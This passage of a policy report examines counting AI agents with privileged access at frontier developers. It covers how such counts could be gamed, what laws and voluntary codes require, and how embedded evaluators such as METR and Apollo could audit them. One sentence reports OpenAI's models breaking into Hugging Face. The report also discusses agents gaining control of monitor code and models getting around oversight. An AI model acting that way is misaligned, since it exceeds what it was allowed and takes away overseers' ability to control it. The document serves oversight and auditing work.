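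Where approvals remain, the developer should also report how many agent-written changes each reviewer handles and what share they send back, because the extra work agents create tends to fall on reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of code updates needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. This is mildly encouraging, because reviewers who had stopped reading would not comment more. But the result is an average over ordinary firms, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a reviewer has forty agent-written changes waiting.

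The review figure can be misread without the other columns. At the example developer, engineers approved 150 changes to oversight code in each of the first four periods and none in the fifth, which would look like a lighter workload if a reader saw only that column.

### How each number could be gamed

Recent reports about Meta and Amazon suggest that staff may inflate AI activity counts when they have a reason to. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes an internal leaderboard of the Meta employees who used the most AI tokens (the small chunks of text that models process, not access tokens). The dashboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some employees set agents to work for hours just to raise their totals. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking.

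The share of code changes that involve agents can also become a target. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that internal Meta documents set a goal for late 2025 of having agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. If managers are pushing the share up for other reasons, it is a poor measure of how much control people have chosen to give up.

These incentives all push the numbers up, whereas a developer that publishes a count of privileged agents for safety reasons would usually want it to be low. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily* reports that some of the Amazon staff used MeshClaw, an in-house agent platform that can start code deployments. If employees run such agents only to improve their ranking, a safety count should still include the extra agent-hours, because an agent could deploy code during them even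 though the work is pointless.

Each measure in the panel offers its own way to get a lower figure while leaving the agents just as powerful.

| Measure | How to lower it without reducing agents' power | Rule that would prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Role-and-system pairs | Merge several roles into one, or list several systems as one | Keep the list of systems fixed, and show the number of agents for each |
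| Peak instances | Give the access to one go-between program that carries out the agents' requests | Count effective access |
| Agent-hours | Stop the clock whenever an agent is waiting | Count from start to stop |
| Unapproved share of changes | Bundle many agent changes into one, or have a person click "approve" on everything | Report the size of changes, and test the reviewers with planted faults |
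| People with the same access | Leave access with staff who no longer need it, so that the agents look few by comparison | Show how many people used the access in the past 90 days |

Some of these tricks would greatly lower the counts. If the example developer's agents combined every ten changes into one, they would make 800 changes a month instead of 8,000, and their share of all changes would fall from 80% to 29%. If all 119 agents sent their requests through one go-between, a count of granted access would fall from 119 to one.

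The role-and-system pairs did best in the four tests, but they may be the easiest to game. If the developer replaced its three roles with a single "general agent" that had all their access, the number of open pairs would fall from five to four, one for each protected system, even though every agent could now copy the model weights. A developer that published only the pairs would therefore seem to improve by abandoning least privilege. The change would show up in the panel, where the peak number of agents with access to the weights would rise from 2 to 119.

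A change in the counting rule can also hide a change in access. Suppose that, in the same month as the fourth change, the developer starts listing its training code and oversight code together as "internal code". The coding agent then has one pair for internal code and one for the cluster, and the other two roles have one each, so the total is four, the same as at the start. The published count would not change in the month when 80 agents gained control of the monitor. If the developer follows the OECD rule and publishes that month's count under both lists, readers will see five under the old list and four under the new one.

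## Who could report the number and who could check it

A developer could produce the whole panel from its own records, but it could also lower most of the figures without reducing its agents' power, so the panel is much more useful if someone outside the company can check it.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their agents mainly in risk reports, safety frameworks and the system cards that accompany model releases. None of these developers appears to publish a count of agents with privileged access. The closest figures don't include the agents' level of access.

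| Published figure | What it counts | Scope | Level of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: about 30,000 agents | Agents running at any one time in August 2026 | Its most-used internal platform | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% of tasks | Share of tasks | AI development | Not stated |
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Agent time | Research organisation | Not stated |
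| OpenAI: 99.9% monitored | Share of traffic | Internal coding agents | Not stated |

The 26% figure comes from a list of criticisms of Anthropic by AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The figure is a share, so it could stay the same even if the number of agents tripled.

Anthropic's risk reports would be a natural place for a count. Under the third version of its scaling policy, the company plans to issue one every three to six months, with evidence, threat models and mitigations, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so it could later drop a count from the reports. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has covered some large-scale internal deployments since September 2025, but it does not define "large-scale" by a number of agents.

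A public report may also give a different impression from the private one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and looked at other internal data. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public version understated how much AI development at the company was speeding up. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could publish its own estimates.

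### What four legal instruments require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering this subject. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by insiders. The framework must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, such as the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that internal risk. The law doesn't require a count of agents with privileged access, but a developer could include one in the summary, which is exempt from public records requests.

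New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to closely follow California's law. Both laws require published frameworks and incident reports, but neither requires a count of agents.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the auditors check a developer against its own published framework, they will examine agents' access only to the extent that the framework covers it. They would then check any count the framework promised, which may discourage developers from promising one.

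Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security measures are the most specific of the four. Signatories commit to explicitly authorising which people and software may access unreleased weights, and to reviewing those authorisations at least every six months. The code also treats models as a possible insider threat. A developer that follows it should already have a list from which to count the software authorised to access its weights. That count would fill in only part of the panel's row for stored weights, because the list need not separate AI agents from ordinary programs or include indirect routes to the weights.

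The code also provides for outside evaluators, who should have "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice, and propose a taxonomy of access types. Their taxonomy is designed for testing dangerous capabilities, so using it for a count would require adding other types, such as access to permission records.

All four instruments would therefore permit a count, but none requires one. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for independent audits of AI companies, helps to explain why. It rates the California and New York laws as covering information security fully but unintended system behaviour only in part, and an agent that misuses access the company gave it falls into both categories.

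### What an outside checker would need

A checker first needs the counting convention, because nobody can show that a figure is wrong if its rules aren't stated. With the access policy and the underlying permission records, the checker can build its own graph of effective access and compare the result with the developer's. It also needs a sample of logs to check whether practice matches the policy, and a way to look for agents missing from the inventory.

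A random sample is a weak test of the smallest and most important groups of agents. Suppose 20 of a developer's 10,000 agents can change oversight code without approval, but the developer lists them as needing it. A checker who examines 300 agents at random has about a 54% chance of missing all 20. The checker would have to examine about 1,400 agents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

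Searching the graph backwards from the oversight code takes much less work. The logs allow a similar shortcut. The invented developer in the four tests had only 200 changes to oversight code in a month, so a checker could find out who wrote each one and whether anybody approved it. Random samples are better suited to the training code, which changes far more often.

The checker should start the test agents that measure coverage itself, without warning the developer. If it starts 50 and all of them appear in the inventory, the developer is probably missing less than 6% of agents started in the same ways (at 95% confidence). But to do this, the checker needs a company laptop, an account and permission to run agents, which is much of what an employee has.

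Reading the records is also a lot of work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated on site over six days. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Checking a count is more mechanical than reconstructing an attack, and ordinary software could do most of it. If a checker uses agents that can read hidden safety tests, the convention should state whether to include those agents in the count.

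### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators started to get this kind of access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

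Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. But evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrowly scoped work and need approval to publish.

Counting privileged agents does not require any of the excluded information, so the METR team could probably check a count already. The main uncertainty is whether Anthropic's risk staff, and therefore METR, can read the permission records and start their own agents.

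OpenAI named four embedded assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor has its own subject and terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying they get some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation. The examples don't include permission records or sign-in logs.

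| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Obstacle to checking a count |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, including during internal use | Restrictions on talking to staff and on publishing what they say |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitors | Covers one training run at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
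| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's work comes closest to covering agents' access. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, with internal deployment in scope. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff interviews only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If an engineer mentioned that her team runs forty unregistered agents, Apollo would have to find them in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that publicly.

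Informal remarks like that one are a good way to find unlisted agents, but OpenAI's assessors will hear fewer of them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo can talk freely only with pre-approved employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

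The restriction on Transluce could be the most serious one for a count. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the agreement bars it from publishing results related to internal-only models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Developers often run their newest agents on unreleased models, so a similar clause in an agreement about a count could keep those agents out of the published number.

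OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to that. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so OpenAI had no agreed standard to meet.

### How far each level of audit would go

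*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how confident the auditor can be in the conclusions. The levels adapt well to counts of agents, though they were not designed for them.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it could establish about a count | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months, some internal documents, mostly the company's word | The figures follow the stated convention and agree with each other | Any gap between documents and practice |
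| 2, moderate | Months, log samples, decision records, staff interviews | The count is right for the systems sampled | Agents in systems outside the sample |
| 3, high | Years, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | The count is right across the company, and changes show up promptly | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, unannounced inspections | Nobody has hidden agents on purpose | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

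The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters more for detecting agents than for detecting training runs. At level 3, an auditor with good records of computing use can detect a large undisclosed training run. A single agent uses far less computing power, and *Frontier AI Auditing* expects auditors to detect relatively small hidden jobs only at level 4. It estimates that level 4 might be ready in late 2027 at the earliest, if investment starts soon.

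Level 2 would be enough for most purposes. The most likely errors in a count are forgotten laptops, old exceptions and badly matched records. None of these involves deceit, and level 2 is meant to catch such sloppiness. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates the cost of level 2 at $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. These estimates are for auditing all or much of a company's safety practices, so adding a count to an audit already under way should cost far less.

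METR's team at Anthropic has more access than level 2 requires in some respects, but it lacks the authority to examine everything, which defines level 3. Its earlier review of part of Anthropic's February risk report was closer to level 1. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material from the first round as five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, which would not be enough to check a count of agents.

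Any audit result also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this "configuration drift" and proposes that level 3 certifications degrade automatically when something material changes. For a count of privileged agents, dropping an approval requirement should qualify as a material change. Otherwise, a developer could drop the requirement the day after an audit and still cite the audit for a year.

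### Publication, confidential reports and industry totals

Developers have two reasons to keep the details private. The first is security, since an attacker would want to know which agents can copy the weights and by what route. The number of such agents is much less useful to an attacker than their names, accounts or permissions, so security is a strong reason to withhold the access graph but a fairly weak reason to withhold the panel.

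The other reason is competition. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's November report, saying that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help others go faster. Agent-hours might reveal a little of this, because they show how heavily a developer relies on agents. But OpenAI has already published a ratio of agent time to human time for its whole research organisation, and a rival would probably gain little from learning how many agents can edit the monitor.

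A developer that still objects to exact figures could publish ranges, such as 0, 1–9, 10–99, 100–999 and 1,000 or more. The two storage agents in the earlier example would appear as "1–9", and the jump from 0 to 80 agents with control of the oversight code would still be obvious. Zero needs its own range to make such jumps clear. However, the ranges would hide a rise from 100 agents to 900.

Industry totals hide much more. Suppose three developers report how many of their agents can change oversight code without a person's approval.

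| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0 | 80 |
| Developer B | 300 | 200 |
| Developer C | 150 | 150 |
| Industry total | 450 | 430 |

The total falls slightly in the half-year when developer A stops requiring human approval for changes to its monitor. Totals also would not protect the companies very well, because each can subtract its own figure to learn the sum of the others', and there are few others.

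Confidential reports to a government avoid most of these problems, because the agency can receive the full panel, and even the routes, without anyone publishing them. California's summaries already offer a channel. But the agency needs staff who can tell a real change from a change in bookkeeping, and a single leak could expose several developers' weak points. Numbers reported to a government can still be wrong, as the GAO's audit of security clearance statistics showed. The public would also have to trust that someone was reading the reports.

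METR has tried combining confidential and public reporting. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information about the AI agents they use internally. METR reported privately first, then published a joint report containing what the companies had approved. It added that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement is very useful to readers who cannot see the redactions, but METR's later report on Anthropic shows that an evaluator cannot always make one.

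The same arrangement would work for a count. The developer would publish its convention and its panel, in ranges if necessary, and give the permission records and logs only to the checker. The checker would then state publicly whether the panel was right, what coverage it had measured, and whether any redaction would change a reader's view.

Such an arrangement would also need a rule about delays. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a security flaw, which an attacker could use as soon as it became public. But if the finding is a count of agents with privileged access, a developer could use the delay to remove access from 80 agents and then truthfully publish a count of zero. The published figure should therefore be the peak for the period before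 the checker's finding, with a note that the developer has since removed the access.
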